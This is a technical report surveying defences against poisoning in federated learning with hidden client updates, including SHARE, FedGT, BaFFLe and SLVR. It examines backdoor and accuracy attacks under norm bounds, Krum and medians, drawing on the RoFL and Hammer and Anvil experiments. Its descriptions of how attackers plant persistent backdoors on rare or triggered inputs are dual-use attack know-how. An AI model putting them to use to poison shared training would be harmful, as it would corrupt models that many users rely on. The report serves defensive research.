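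### Cheaper tests that reveal more

Before SLVR, Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, tested hidden models on clients' private data to measure each organisation's contribution, mainly using homomorphic encryption. The Shapley value is the improvement a client brings when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. Calculating it exactly requires the accuracy of a model for every non-empty subset of clients, or 1,023 models for ten clients. Zheng and colleagues reduce the work by skipping test examples that hardly affect the result and by avoiding multiplications between two encrypted numbers. A defence needs to test only one model per client, but it has to withstand clients that lie about their test data.

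Other systems avoid the need for MPC by letting validators see some information about the updates. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) has clients test models that the server builds from groups of updates, with noise added for privacy. *FLShield* (2023) gives validators models that blend each update with similar ones. This makes it harder to reconstruct one client's data, but whoever builds the blended models has to compare the updates first.

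*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) returns to zero-knowledge proofs and argues for testing on private data because a fixed public set covers fewer cases. Its Groth16 proof shows that the published outputs and loss (a measure of error) come from the committed model and test data. Publishing these values reveals more than SLVR does, since SLVR hides the scores. The proof cannot show that the test data are representative, so a malicious participant can still choose a misleading sample. Whoever produces such a proof ordinarily needs to know both the model and the data, whereas SLVR prevents the owners of the model and the data from seeing each other's inputs.

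*PoCQ* (2026), a system without a central server, gives up the most secrecy. Participants commit to their updates, then disclose them to small committees, which compare them with updates they already hold. This geometric check takes a validator only 125 milliseconds per round, and the whole protocol adds about 8% overhead to a round in experiments with 20 participants. But it checks an update's position, not its accuracy, and an attacker that knows the defence can place a poisoned update within the range of honest ones. Participants who can let a few others read their updates could add ordinary accuracy tests just as easily, so SLVR's extra computation is worthwhile only for participants who can't.

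## Defences that see only sums over groups of clients

The server can combine secure aggregation with a robust rule, without any MPC or proofs, by splitting the clients into small groups. It runs ordinary secure aggregation inside each group and applies a median or a similar rule to the group averages. This has much less overhead than the methods in the previous sections, but the server sees sums over a few clients instead of one sum over all of them.

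Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo call their version SHARE in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021). Suppose nine clients form three random groups and propose these changes to one parameter.

| Group | Updates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 90 | 34 |

The server receives only the three averages and takes their median, 6. The median limits the influence of the malicious client that sent 90, but it also discards the honest values 5 and 7 from the same group.

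Grouping reduces the work of masking, because clients share masks only within their group. With 120 clients in groups of five, each client needs four masks instead of 119. Group averages also vary less than single updates, which helps rules that rely on honest inputs being similar. Velicheti and colleagues ran a test without attackers in which each client held images from only two of ten classes. The median and Krum failed on single updates but did better on group averages.

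### How large the groups can be

One malicious client is enough to spoil a group's average. If a share $a$ of the clients is malicious, a random group of $s$ clients is clean with probability

$$(1-a)^s .$$

When $a = 10\%$ of clients are malicious, the expected share of groups with no malicious client is 53% for groups of six and 48% for groups of seven. A median needs a majority of groups to be clean, so in expectation it fails for groups of seven or more. The largest group size that keeps a clean majority in expectation is roughly $0.69/a$, which is three clients if 20% are malicious, 13 if 5% are, and 68 if 1% are.

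Judging a defence by the expected share of clean groups is too lenient, because the number of clean groups varies from round to round. The following figures are calculated for 120 clients, 12 of them malicious.

| Group size | Number of groups | Rounds in which at least half the groups contain an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | None |
| 5 | 24 | 6% |
| 6 | 20 | 52% |
| 8 | 15 | 87% |

Groups of six pass the test on average but fail in about half of all rounds, and in those rounds attackers who all push in the same direction can control the median. Groups of four never fail, since 12 attackers can spoil at most 12 of the 30 groups. This matches the worst-case result of Velicheti and colleagues that a rule that tolerates $q_0$ bad inputs tolerates only $q_0/s$ malicious clients when it works on groups of $s$.

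Experiments by Velicheti and colleagues in 2021 show the same decline. With 60 clients, 12 of whom trained on mislabelled photographs, the trimmed mean and Krum did well with groups of three, but accuracy fell as the groups grew, and training began to diverge. The success with groups of three is weaker evidence than it looks. About ten of the 20 groups would have contained an attacker, but the trimmed mean removed only a third of the averages from each end, and it is safe only against as many bad values as it removes from one end. Velicheti and colleagues count the values removed from both ends, which makes the tolerance look twice as large. The trimmed mean probably coped because mislabelling is a mild attack, as they acknowledge. They tested a stronger, coordinated attack on both rules with only three malicious clients.

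SHARE also works with Zeno++, a rule that needs no clean majority. The server computes a gradient on its own data and accepts a group's average if the average is not too large and points in a direction that should reduce the error. In the mislabelling test, Zeno++ matched the accuracy of training without attackers at every group size. But the server needed a sample of 5% of the training data, with equal numbers of examples from each class. An operator with such data could also consider FLTrust on hidden updates, which does not discard honest clients for sharing a group with attackers.

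### Regrouping the same updates

An honest client shares its group with at least one attacker with probability $1-(1-a)^{s-1}$, or 34% for groups of five and $a = 10\%$. To recover some of the lost updates, SHARE can regroup the clients several times within a round, using the same updates, and average the results. With three draws, only 4% of honest clients share a group with an attacker every time.

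However, every draw of groups gives the server more equations about the same unknown updates. Suppose four clients hold the updates 5, 8, 4 and 10, and the server pairs them in three different ways.

| Pairs | Sums |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 13 and 14 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 9 and 18 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 15 and 12 |

Client 1's update is $(13 + 9 - 12)/2 = 5$, and the others follow by subtraction. In general, each draw gives the server $n/s$ sums, so it needs at least $s$ draws to work out all $n$ unknown updates. It needs slightly more in practice, because the sums in every draw add up to the same total.

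Velicheti and colleagues state this limit, but their default settings exceed it. They use ten draws, with groups of three in many experiments. With 60 clients, that gives the server 200 sums of 60 unknown updates, from which it could almost certainly calculate every update, defeating secure aggregation. Ten draws also require each client to upload ten masked copies of its update. Velicheti and colleagues often got good results from a single draw, and an operator who wants to keep updates private should use only one.

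### Leakage over many rounds

Drawing new groups once per round is safer because the updates change between rounds. But clients' models change very little late in training, and a server could also send out the same model twice. In *Securing Secure Aggregation*, Güler and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary secure aggregation with a random selection of clients in each round. They found that in the worst case, where the clients' models do not change, the server can reconstruct individual models after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients.

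That result assumes one sum per round. A grouped defence reveals $n/s$ sums per round, so by the same arithmetic slightly more than $s$ rounds could be enough for the reconstruction, though changes in the models make it less exact. The risk is greatest for hospitals or banks that take part in every round, and small for a phone that takes part once.

Fixed groups prevent this leak because the server only sees sums over the same members. But a fixed group can take part only when all its members are available. In a compromise proposed by So and colleagues, small batches of clients always take part together, while the server combines different batches in each round. The server can then never isolate fewer clients than one batch. They prove that if each round includes at most half the clients, any selection method with this guarantee must use such batches.

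The test used 120 clients, with 12 selected per round. The last column below is a calculation that assumes each client is unavailable 30% of the time.

| Batch size | Possible selections | Rounds that can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | About $10^{16}$ | Nearly all |
| 3 | About 91,000 | Nearly all |
| 6 | 190 | 70% |
| 12 (fixed groups) | 10 | 13% |

In the experiments, fixed groups gave the best privacy but the lowest accuracy. Smaller batches were nearly as accurate as random selection when clients had similar data.

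Fixed groups would do additional harm in SHARE, because an attacker would spoil the same honest clients' contributions throughout training. Batches could help here too. If the server reshuffled fixed pairs into groups of four, it would still take the median over new groups in every round, and no combination of sums would isolate fewer than two clients.

### Who draws the groups

SHARE assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious server could expose an honest client's update by placing that client in a group of five with four accomplices. With a single sum over 100 clients, it would need 99 accomplices.

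*ClusterGuard*, by Zhao, Wan and Guan, uses verifiable random functions to choose the groups. The output of such a function looks random but comes with a proof that its owner computed it correctly, so participants can check that nobody manipulated the choice. ClusterGuard then filters out poisoned contributions by their length and direction. According to the abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), it is more than twice as efficient as advanced secure aggregation methods and loses little accuracy with 20% malicious clients. At that share, most groups have no malicious members only if groups are limited to three clients or fewer. With larger groups, the filters must work even though most groups include a malicious client.

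*DSFL*, a more recent design, combines groups with two servers. *DSFL* (2025) also argues that LSFL, an earlier two-server system, is insecure.

### Finding attackers with overlapping groups

A median over separate groups discards the honest clients in an attacker's group along with the attacker. If the groups overlap, the server can work out which client is responsible. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

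Suppose nine clients form a square, and each row and each column is a group.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
| Row 2 | Client 4 | Client 5 | Client 6 |
| Row 3 | Client 7 | Client 8 | Client 9 |

The server receives six sums and tests each for signs of poisoning. If only row 2 and column C fail, client 6 is the likely attacker. Rows 1 and 2 and columns A and B fail if clients 1 and 5 are both malicious, but also if clients 2 and 4 are, so the server has to estimate how likely each client is to be malicious.

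No combination of these six sums isolates fewer than three clients. In FedGT's main experiments, 15 clients form eight overlapping groups of four, and Xhemrishi and colleagues claim that this gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients. Their proof is based on the number of clients in each combination, not on how much each client contributes. So and colleagues warn that this kind of privacy definition is weak, because a combination dominated by one client nearly reveals that client's model.

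The proof also covers only the group sums. In the square, the rows add up to the total of all nine updates, so if the server also summed the other eight updates from the same round, it could subtract to find client 6's update. A client excluded by mistake would then lose its privacy as well as its place in training. The server should collect new updates before it computes the next sum.

### How well FedGT identifies attackers

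FedGT's server measures how well each group's model performs on 100 validation examples. It also reduces part of each model to a single number that captures the main difference between the groups. It then clusters the groups by these two values, treats the best-performing cluster as clean, and marks all other groups as suspicious.

The server uses the marks to calculate each client's odds of being malicious, assuming each test is wrong 5% of the time. One version of FedGT estimates the number of attackers and removes that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. The other removes every client whose odds pass a threshold. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran the test in one round of each training run, which roughly doubled the traffic in that round.

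In these experiments on small colour photographs, malicious clients labelled horses as deer. The table shows the percentage of horses that the final model classified as deer.

| Malicious clients among 15 | No defence | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold | Server knows the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

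With five attackers, the threshold version nearly eliminated the attack but also removed honest clients. Overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defence and 80.5% when the server knew which clients were attackers. The version that estimates the number of attackers kept accuracy at 79.5% but stopped less of the attack.

The group tests were wrong in 2% to 9% of cases on digits and colour photographs. On images of skin lesions, where the clients' data differed a lot, the error rate reached 19.5% for the attack that relabelled melanomas as moles. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this partly to honest clients whose unusual data made the model worse.

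FedGT's designers also simulated the identification step with a 5% error rate in the group tests. Their combined score for missed attackers and false alarms is equivalent to about 0.3 misjudged clients with two attackers, two with three attackers, and four or five with five attackers. One reason for the increase is that every group can contain an attacker, and FedGT then marks every client as suspect. The designers chose the groups so that this happens at most 20% of the time with five attackers.

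These experiments covered only poisoned training data and did not test crafted updates or adaptive attacks. An attacker that knows when the single test takes place could behave honestly in that round. Repeating the test would close this gap, but it would also increase traffic and give the server more group sums to combine.

### Letting clients judge the combined model

When the group includes every client in the round, the server sees a single sum, so only the resulting model can be tested. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients test this model on their own private data. It works with ordinary secure aggregation because it tests only the combined effect of the updates, whereas SLVR, described in the previous section, tests each update separately.

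In each round, the server sends the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients, who act as validators. For every class, each validator measures how often each model misses that class and how often it wrongly predicts it. The validator calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change stands out from the earlier ones. The server returns to the previous model if at least $q$ validators vote against the new one.

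Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe in 2020 against a backdoor planted by one client, using $q = 5$. Using 21 past models, the validators detected every attack in the main test. They rejected 2–3% of clean models on colour photographs and none on handwritten characters. When the server alone tested models on its own small dataset, it rejected 11–19% of clean models on the photographs.

The results depend heavily on the number of past models. With 11 instead of 21, the system missed every attack on handwritten characters. With 31, the validators missed 20–60% of the attacks on photographs. Each run contained only three attacks, and Andreina and colleagues repeated it five times, so these rates are rough.

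They also tested an adaptive attacker that made sure its update passed the check on its own data. The validators missed 11% of these attacks under one of three splits of the data between clients and server, and none under the other two. When the server also voted, they missed none. The attack is difficult because the attacker cannot see the data that other clients will use to judge the model.

Malicious validators weaken the vote. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the system tolerates three among ten, provided that no more than half of the honest ones misjudge a poisoned model. But three or four correct votes from the seven honest validators would not reach $q = 5$. The server would have to lower $q$ to 4, and would then reject the poisoned model only if at least four honest validators noticed the attack. But at $q = 4$, three malicious validators need only one mistaken honest vote to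 reject a clean model. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, a random set of ten validators contains more than three malicious clients in about 0.8% of rounds.

The past models add about 200 MB of downloads for each selected client, which Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce to about 20 MB. Rejections can add much more overhead. The server cannot tell which client poisoned the model, so it discards the whole round, including the honest updates, and the attacker can try again. With ten contributors per round and 10% of 100 clients malicious, 67% of rounds include at least one attacker. If attackers always triggered a rejection, only a third of the rounds would count, and training would take three times as long.

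## Backdoor attacks on models protected by hidden checks

A norm bound limits how much a client can change the model in one round, but a backdoor may need only small changes. Early studies seemed to disagree about how well the bound works against backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reported that shortening long updates considerably limits the backdoor attacks known at the time. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) presented attacks that stay within the bound and target inputs that honest clients rarely have. Lycklama and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings in experiments published alongside the RoFL protocol between 2021 and 2023. Their results concern the norm bound itself, so they also apply to other protocols that enforce one.

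### RoFL's attack experiments

One task used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, each of whom was a client, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The other used the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which Lycklama and colleagues divided unevenly among 100 clients, 40 of whom took part in each round. When the attacks began, the models were already 88% accurate on digits and 80% accurate on photographs.

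The attacker wanted the model to misclassify particular kinds of unaltered image. Some of these resembled images that many honest clients had, while others were rare or absent in the honest clients' data.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Common target | Ordinary sevens read as ones | Green cars labelled as birds |
| Rare target | Sevens with a crossbar read as ones | One airline's planes labelled as trucks |
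| One malicious client's share of a round | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The malicious clients knew the bound and could send any update within it. Lycklama and colleagues tried three published attacks designed for this situation. They measured success as the share of target images that the model classified as the attacker wanted. For green cars, this share is a rough estimate because it comes from 200 altered versions of each of only three photographs.

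### Attacks on common inputs

Without a bound on the size of updates, one malicious client could plant the backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. An L2 bound of 4.0 on digits and 5.0 on photographs stopped all three attacks when the attacker took part in only one round.

An attacker who controls a client in every round is harder to stop. Without a bound, the attack's success rate stayed above 95% on digits and 80% on photographs. The result with a bound depended on how tight the bound was.

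| Effect of the L2 bound | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Slows honest training unnecessarily | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Stops the persistent attack with hardly any loss of accuracy | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Lets the attack succeed | 10 | 30 |

A fairly wide range of bounds works, so an operator doesn't need to find an exact value. A bound based on the median length of the clients' updates also worked in both tasks, as did an L-infinity bound of 0.01 on digits and 0.05 on photographs.

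The protection weakens as the attacker controls more clients. On digits, the attack's success rate was close to zero with up to two malicious clients among the 30 in each round but exceeded 50% with eight. On photographs, it was low with up to two malicious clients among 40 and exceeded 50% with 20.

Lycklama and colleagues also tested attackers who followed the training program and only mislabelled their data. Under the norm bound, these attackers achieved at least 60% of the success of those who crafted their updates. The bound therefore removes much of the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. Even a zero-knowledge proof that a client ran the correct training program would not stop these attacks, because the attackers do run it correctly, but on mislabelled data.

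### Attacks on rare inputs

For rare targets, a norm bound still stopped an attacker who attacked in only one round. But an attacker who controlled one client in every round slowly planted the backdoor despite the bound, reaching 50% success after about 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs. Under the same bounds, success on the common targets stayed below 10% throughout training.

The difference comes mostly from the data honest clients hold. Many have ordinary sevens, so their updates keep correcting a model that reads sevens as ones. Few or none have sevens with a crossbar, so hardly any updates correct that error. When Lycklama and colleagues removed the bound and let the attacker act once, the backdoor for common inputs almost disappeared within a few rounds, while the one for crossbar sevens lasted at least 200 rounds.

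Two further tests support this explanation. In one, the attacker targeted images of random noise, which no honest client has. The model learned the false labels almost perfectly in under 100 rounds despite the bound. In the other, the attacker added an artificial pattern, called a trigger, to the common targets. This raised the attack's success rate by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on photographs. An attacker can therefore turn a common input into a rare one if it can alter the input when the model is in use.

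Lycklama and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent to learning. Real data contain many small groups of unusual examples, and theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman suggests that a model has to memorize such examples to classify them well. For example, if only one client in a thousand has photographs of a rare plant, the model can't learn the plant's name unless that client's small updates can change its predictions. A client needs no more influence than that to teach the model a wrong name, so a bound tight enough to block the wrong name would also block the right one.

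This is a good argument against expecting any norm bound to solve the problem, but it does not rule out defences that use other information, such as clean examples of the rare group. The experiments are also an extreme case, because CIFAR-10 contains no planes of the chosen airline and honest clients therefore could not correct the error. In a system with many European users, sevens written with a crossbar would be common, and the same attack would probably be much less effective.

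Limiting memorization might also help. Lycklama and colleagues mention regularization, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely, and the noise added by differential privacy. Both can reduce accuracy, particularly for people whose data are unusual.

### A persistent client among twenty

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, draw a much less favourable conclusion about norm bounds. In their main experiments, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10 and all took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to assign a chosen label to any image with a trigger, and Fenaux and colleagues counted the attack as successful if it worked on more than half of them.

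With one malicious client and a norm bound, the backdoor worked on 90% of images with one kind of trigger and 99% with another. With eight malicious clients, it succeeded under every bound tested. A tighter bound delayed the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy by up to 20%.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that favour the attacker in the later one.

| Photograph task | Lycklama and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
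|---|---|---|
| Clients in a round | 40 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Malicious share of a round | 2.5% for one client, up to 50% | 5% for one client, up to 40% |
| Most that one client can move the model per round, with bound $B$ | $B/100$ | $B/20$ |
| Honest clients' data | Differ | Similar in the main tests |
| Attacker's knowledge | The bound | The bound and all honest updates |
| Target | Common or rare images, mostly unaltered | Any image with a trigger |

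The figure $B/100$ comes from a setting in the earlier experiments where the server applied only 40% of each average to the model. With the same bound, one malicious client in the later experiments could therefore push the model five times as far per round.

Fenaux and colleagues note that their attack on norm bounding doesn't use knowledge of the honest updates, so secure aggregation would not weaken the attack.

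The measurements hardly conflict. Both groups found that one persistent client can plant a backdoor on rare inputs within a norm bound, and an image with a trigger is a rare input under the earlier classification. The attack on triggered images was more successful in the later experiments, but the malicious client also had more influence in them. Fenaux and colleagues did not attack common, unaltered inputs in these tests, so their results do not contradict the main positive finding for norm bounds.

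The disagreement is about which attacker an operator should plan for. The later experiments are much more realistic for a group of 20 hospitals that all take part in every round. The one-round attack matters more in a system with millions of phones, and a norm bound stops it.

### Attacks on Krum and medians, and a combined defence

More elaborate rules did not do much better on their own. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, but a harmful update can be close to honest ones. In one test, a single malicious client knew all the honest updates, and Krum selected its update in every round. The backdoor worked on 97% of images with one trigger and nearly all with the other, averaged over three runs. Most older attacks, which were not designed for Krum, succeeded on less than 5% of images.

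Fenaux and colleagues also tested the median of group averages, the rule that SHARE applies to hidden updates. One malicious client among 20 achieved a backdoor success rate of only around 6%, but two achieved 78% to nearly 100%, depending on the trigger. Two clients can corrupt at most two groups, and the median limits how far they can move any single parameter, but small shifts in thousands of parameters add up over many rounds when they all serve the same backdoor. Averaging over ten different groupings of the same updates did not stop two malicious clients either.

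As a remedy, Fenaux and colleagues add a second step after training, in which the server fine-tunes the model on its own clean data, with a learning rate that rises and falls and a limit on the size of each gradient. Without the limit, fine-tuning ruined the model's accuracy and left the backdoor in place.

Their reasoning uses the distance $\delta$ between the average honest and the average malicious update. A filter such as Krum stops attacks with $\delta$ above some value $\delta_1$, because such updates stand out. Fine-tuning removes backdoors with $\delta$ below some value $\delta_2$, because small updates plant them only weakly. An attack on the combination can succeed only if

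$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1 .$$

If $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, no attack succeeds. The argument does not prove this inequality for any particular pair of defences, so it has to be tested experimentally.

The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor still worked after the server fine-tuned the model on 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. Each entry is for the more successful of the two triggers.

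| Malicious clients among 20 | Fine-tuning alone | With norm bound | With median of group averages | With Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 99 | 42 | 85 | 11 |
| 4 | 92 | 68 | 99 | 19 |
| 8 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 36 |
| Model accuracy | 78–82 | 84 | 78–82 | 70–76 |

Krum with fine-tuning kept every backdoor below the 50% threshold, including when the clients' photographs differed and in a test on handwritten digits. That threshold is generous, though, because a backdoor that works on 36% of images could still be useful to an attacker who can try several times, for instance to get past a face-recognition system.

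The combination also reduces accuracy. Krum normally uses one client's update per round and discards the rest, which explains much of why its accuracy is 70–76%, compared with 84% for a norm bound. With only 500 clean images, accuracy fell to 57–64% for Krum and 68–76% for the norm bound. But using the smaller set removed more backdoors in the other combinations, perhaps because the model overfitted to the new images and lost more of what it had learned.

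Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacks also adapt to the combination of filter and fine-tuning, because they make each malicious update as large as the filter allows, which should help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. They tested Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, only on a model with no filter. With eight malicious clients, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 35.7%. An attack designed both to pass the filter and to survive fine-tuning would be a harder test.

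### Running the combination on hidden updates

The fine-tuning step needs no cryptography because the server already has the finished model. An operator could therefore add it immediately to any of the protocols in this report, such as ACORN or Armadillo, and the server would learn nothing more about the clients' updates. In the experiments above, a norm bound with fine-tuning worked against one or two malicious clients among 20 but failed against four.

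Krum requires one of the protocols that compute distances between hidden updates. The single-server protocols reveal these distances to the server, while ABBR keeps them secret but needs two servers. With only 20 clients, there are just 190 distances to compute.

A more basic obstacle is that Krum outputs one client's complete update. A private system would have to select several updates and reveal only their sum. That would probably also improve accuracy, but it would give malicious updates more chances to be included. The results in the table do not cover this approach.

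Hiding the updates may also make Krum more robust. The attack on Krum used exact knowledge of the honest updates, but secure aggregation hides these from other clients, so attackers would have to estimate them, for example from their own data. Fenaux and colleagues did not test the combination on hidden updates, so how much this would weaken the attack is unknown.

The operator also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data, as with FLTrust. An operator with such data may gain little from federated learning. In the test on handwritten digits, training only on the server's 2,400 images gave 94.7% accuracy, while the least accurate model trained with Krum and fine-tuning reached 97.4%.

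### How often an attacker takes part

Lycklama and colleagues accept that a persistent attacker can plant a backdoor on rare inputs despite a norm bound, but they consider such attackers unlikely in most practical systems. The server picks clients at random from a large population, so an attacker will probably be picked once but not hundreds of times. They estimate that an attacker would have to control more than 1% of clients to participate regularly, which would mean hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system.

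With 3,383 clients and 30 places per round, a single client takes part about once in 113 rounds, so it would need about 8,500 rounds to contribute 75 updates. Honest clients would have a long time between those updates to weaken the backdoor. To fill one place per round on average, the attacker would need 113 clients, or 3.3% of the population. In a population of ten million phones, the same share would be over 300,000.

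This reasoning does not apply to small groups. In the photograph task, each round uses 40 of the 100 clients, so a single client takes part in 40% of rounds. When the clients are hospitals or banks, they usually take part in every round, so one compromised member is a persistent attacker from the start.

Even for phones, the share of malicious devices in the population can understate the attacker's influence, because the server chooses only among available devices. Suppose honest phones are available 5% of the time, and an attacker keeps its own phones always available. If the attacker controls 0.1% of all phones, it controls about 2% of those the server can choose from. An operator can reduce this advantage by limiting how often each device may take part, provided the attacker cannot easily register new ones.

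The argument that compromised clients rarely participate relies on this kind of reasoning about random selection. Lycklama and colleagues support it by citing an earlier analysis of production systems, but they present no records of how often compromised clients took part in a real deployment. How many clients an attacker can realistically compromise is a separate question, which also matters for attacks on overall accuracy.

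Evidence also suggests that attackers do not need to take part in every round. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that accounts for honest clients' later updates. It is one of the three that Lycklama and colleagues tested. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a norm bound and a trigger, the attacker controlled one client in each of 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500. The backdoor reached 100% success and still worked on 60% of triggered images at the end of training, compared with 20% for an older attack.

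Only 100 of the 20,000 contributions in that training run (0.5%) were malicious, but they all came early, so the attacker was present in one out of five of those 500 rounds. With 3,383 clients and 30 places per round, an attacker would need about 23 clients, or 0.7%, to contribute that often. This is less than the 1% that Lycklama and colleagues give for regular participation, but 0.7% of a big system would still be a very large number of phones.

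Text models were harder to attack. Wen and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 29% from the first attack onwards when the attacker took part in 50 consecutive rounds of training a next-word prediction model. The average was 43% with 100 consecutive rounds on a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative.

### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

An attacker's rare participation protects a model only if honest training removes the backdoor between attacks or after the last one. Backdoors from older attacks usually faded this way, but those from several newer attacks last much longer.

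*SPA* (2025) describes a test in which three malicious clients, selected at random by the server, attacked during a window of 100 rounds. The backdoor then worked on more than 90% of its targets for over 900 further rounds. The test had no defence, so it shows how slowly honest updates remove such a backdoor, but not whether the attacker could have planted it under a norm bound.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests a new attack against FLAME, a defense that filters updates and shortens long ones. Malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The new attack's success rate stayed high afterward, while those of two older attacks gradually declined. In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client kept the success rate close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under two robust aggregation rules, and the attack worked for up to 1,200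 rounds under a trimmed mean.

A backdoor's success rate does not always decline steadily after the attack ends. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports experiments in which it fell quickly while it was above 40%, but lower levels persisted for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, under plain averaging, it had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds. A backdoor at that level is easy to overlook, and a norm bound cannot remove it because the bound restricts only new updates. An operator who suspects that attackers took part earlier in training has to treat the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it on clean data, or restore a version from before the attack.

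## Attacks that aim to ruin the model's accuracy

A backdoor attacker can choose inputs that honest clients rarely have, so that few honest updates correct the error. An untargeted attacker lacks this option, because it wants the finished model to fail on ordinary inputs, and honest clients keep training on those. Let $K$ be the set of malicious clients, $w_T$ the model after the last round $T$, and $L(w_T)$ its average loss on clean test data. The attacker's problem is

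$$\max_{u_i^{(t)},\; i \in K,\; t \le T} L(w_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_t\big(u_i^{(t)}\big) = 1,$$

where $V_t$ equals 1 if the defence accepts the update in round $t$. An adaptive attacker knows how $V_t$ works. The defender wants the defence that keeps this maximum as low as possible.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a neural network. With ten malicious clients, 500 rounds and 11 million parameters, the attacker has 55 billion numbers to choose, and each choice changes the model that everyone trains next. Researchers therefore use heuristics, which usually look for the most harmful acceptable update one round at a time. A defence has failed if a heuristic ruins the model, but even if the heuristic doesn't, a better attack might. The accuracy measured in a test is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst attack.

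### Noise, reversed signs and wrong labels

Many tests use attacks that are not tailored to the defence. Choi and colleagues include three of these in their evaluation of SLVR, which tests hidden updates on other clients' private data. The malicious clients add random noise to their updates, reverse the sign of every entry, or train on wrong labels. These attacks do little damage when a norm bound limits the size of the updates.

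Random noise mostly points in harmless directions. A random vector of length $B$ with $d$ entries typically extends only about $B/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction, which is $B/3{,}300$ for 11 million parameters. A client that sends noise of the maximum allowed length $B$ therefore hardly moves the model in the most harmful direction. Noise from several clients also partly cancels out.

Attackers who reverse the signs of their updates only slow training down. If 90 clients send updates that average $g$ and 10 send $-g$, the overall average is $(90g - 10g)/100 = 0.8g$. The model still moves in the right direction, at 80% of the speed.

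Wrong labels don't change the model's best answer as long as correct labels outnumber them. With ten classes, the usual label-flipping test replaces each label $l$ with $9 - l$, so a 3 is labeled as a 6. If 10% of clients do this, roughly 90% of the threes still have the correct label, and the model's best answer for a 3 is still 3.

These attacks can be much stronger when nothing limits the size of the updates. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on updates that the server could read. Adding noise and reversing signs were among the three most effective model poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, but subtler attacks did better on handwritten digits. They also note that the simple attacks are mainly a problem for basic outlier detection, and that rules such as Krum and the median cope well with them. A defence should therefore have to withstand the simple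 attacks, but doing so is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

### How small shifts add up

An adaptive attacker can have all its clients send updates that point in the same harmful direction and stay just within the norm bound $B$. If $k$ of $m$ clients are malicious, they can move the average by at most $kB/m$ per round, as shown earlier. With 10% malicious clients, that is $0.1B$ per round, or $50B$ over 500 rounds if nothing counteracts the shift.

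Honest updates do push back, and a simple model shows how much this helps. Let $x_t$ be the distance by which the attack has displaced the model after $t$ rounds, and suppose honest updates undo a fraction $c$ of it in each round. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-c)\,x_t + \frac{kB}{m}, \qquad x_T = \frac{kB}{cm}\Big(1-(1-c)^T\Big),$$

starting from $x_0 = 0$. The displacement grows until the honest correction in each round equals the malicious push. The following figures use $c = 1\%$ and 500 rounds.

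| Malicious share | Largest shift in one round | After 500 rounds | After 500 rounds without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1B$ | $9.9B$ | $50B$ |
| 1% | $0.01B$ | $0.99B$ | $5B$ |
| 0.1% | $0.001B$ | $0.099B$ | $0.5B$ |
| 0.01% | $0.0001B$ | $0.0099B$ | $0.05B$ |

With 10% malicious clients, the final displacement is about 100 times the shift in a single round. If honest updates undid 10% of the displacement per round instead of 1%, the displacement would level off at $B$. Real training is less regular than this, but the damage probably still grows in proportion to the malicious share and is probably still greatest in directions that honest data correct only weakly.

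### SLVR against four other checks

Choi and colleagues tested whether several validity checks stop such an attack. They used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and measured accuracy after 500 rounds, averaged over ten runs. They trained LeNet-5 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and ResNet-18 on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and photographs from CIFAR-10.

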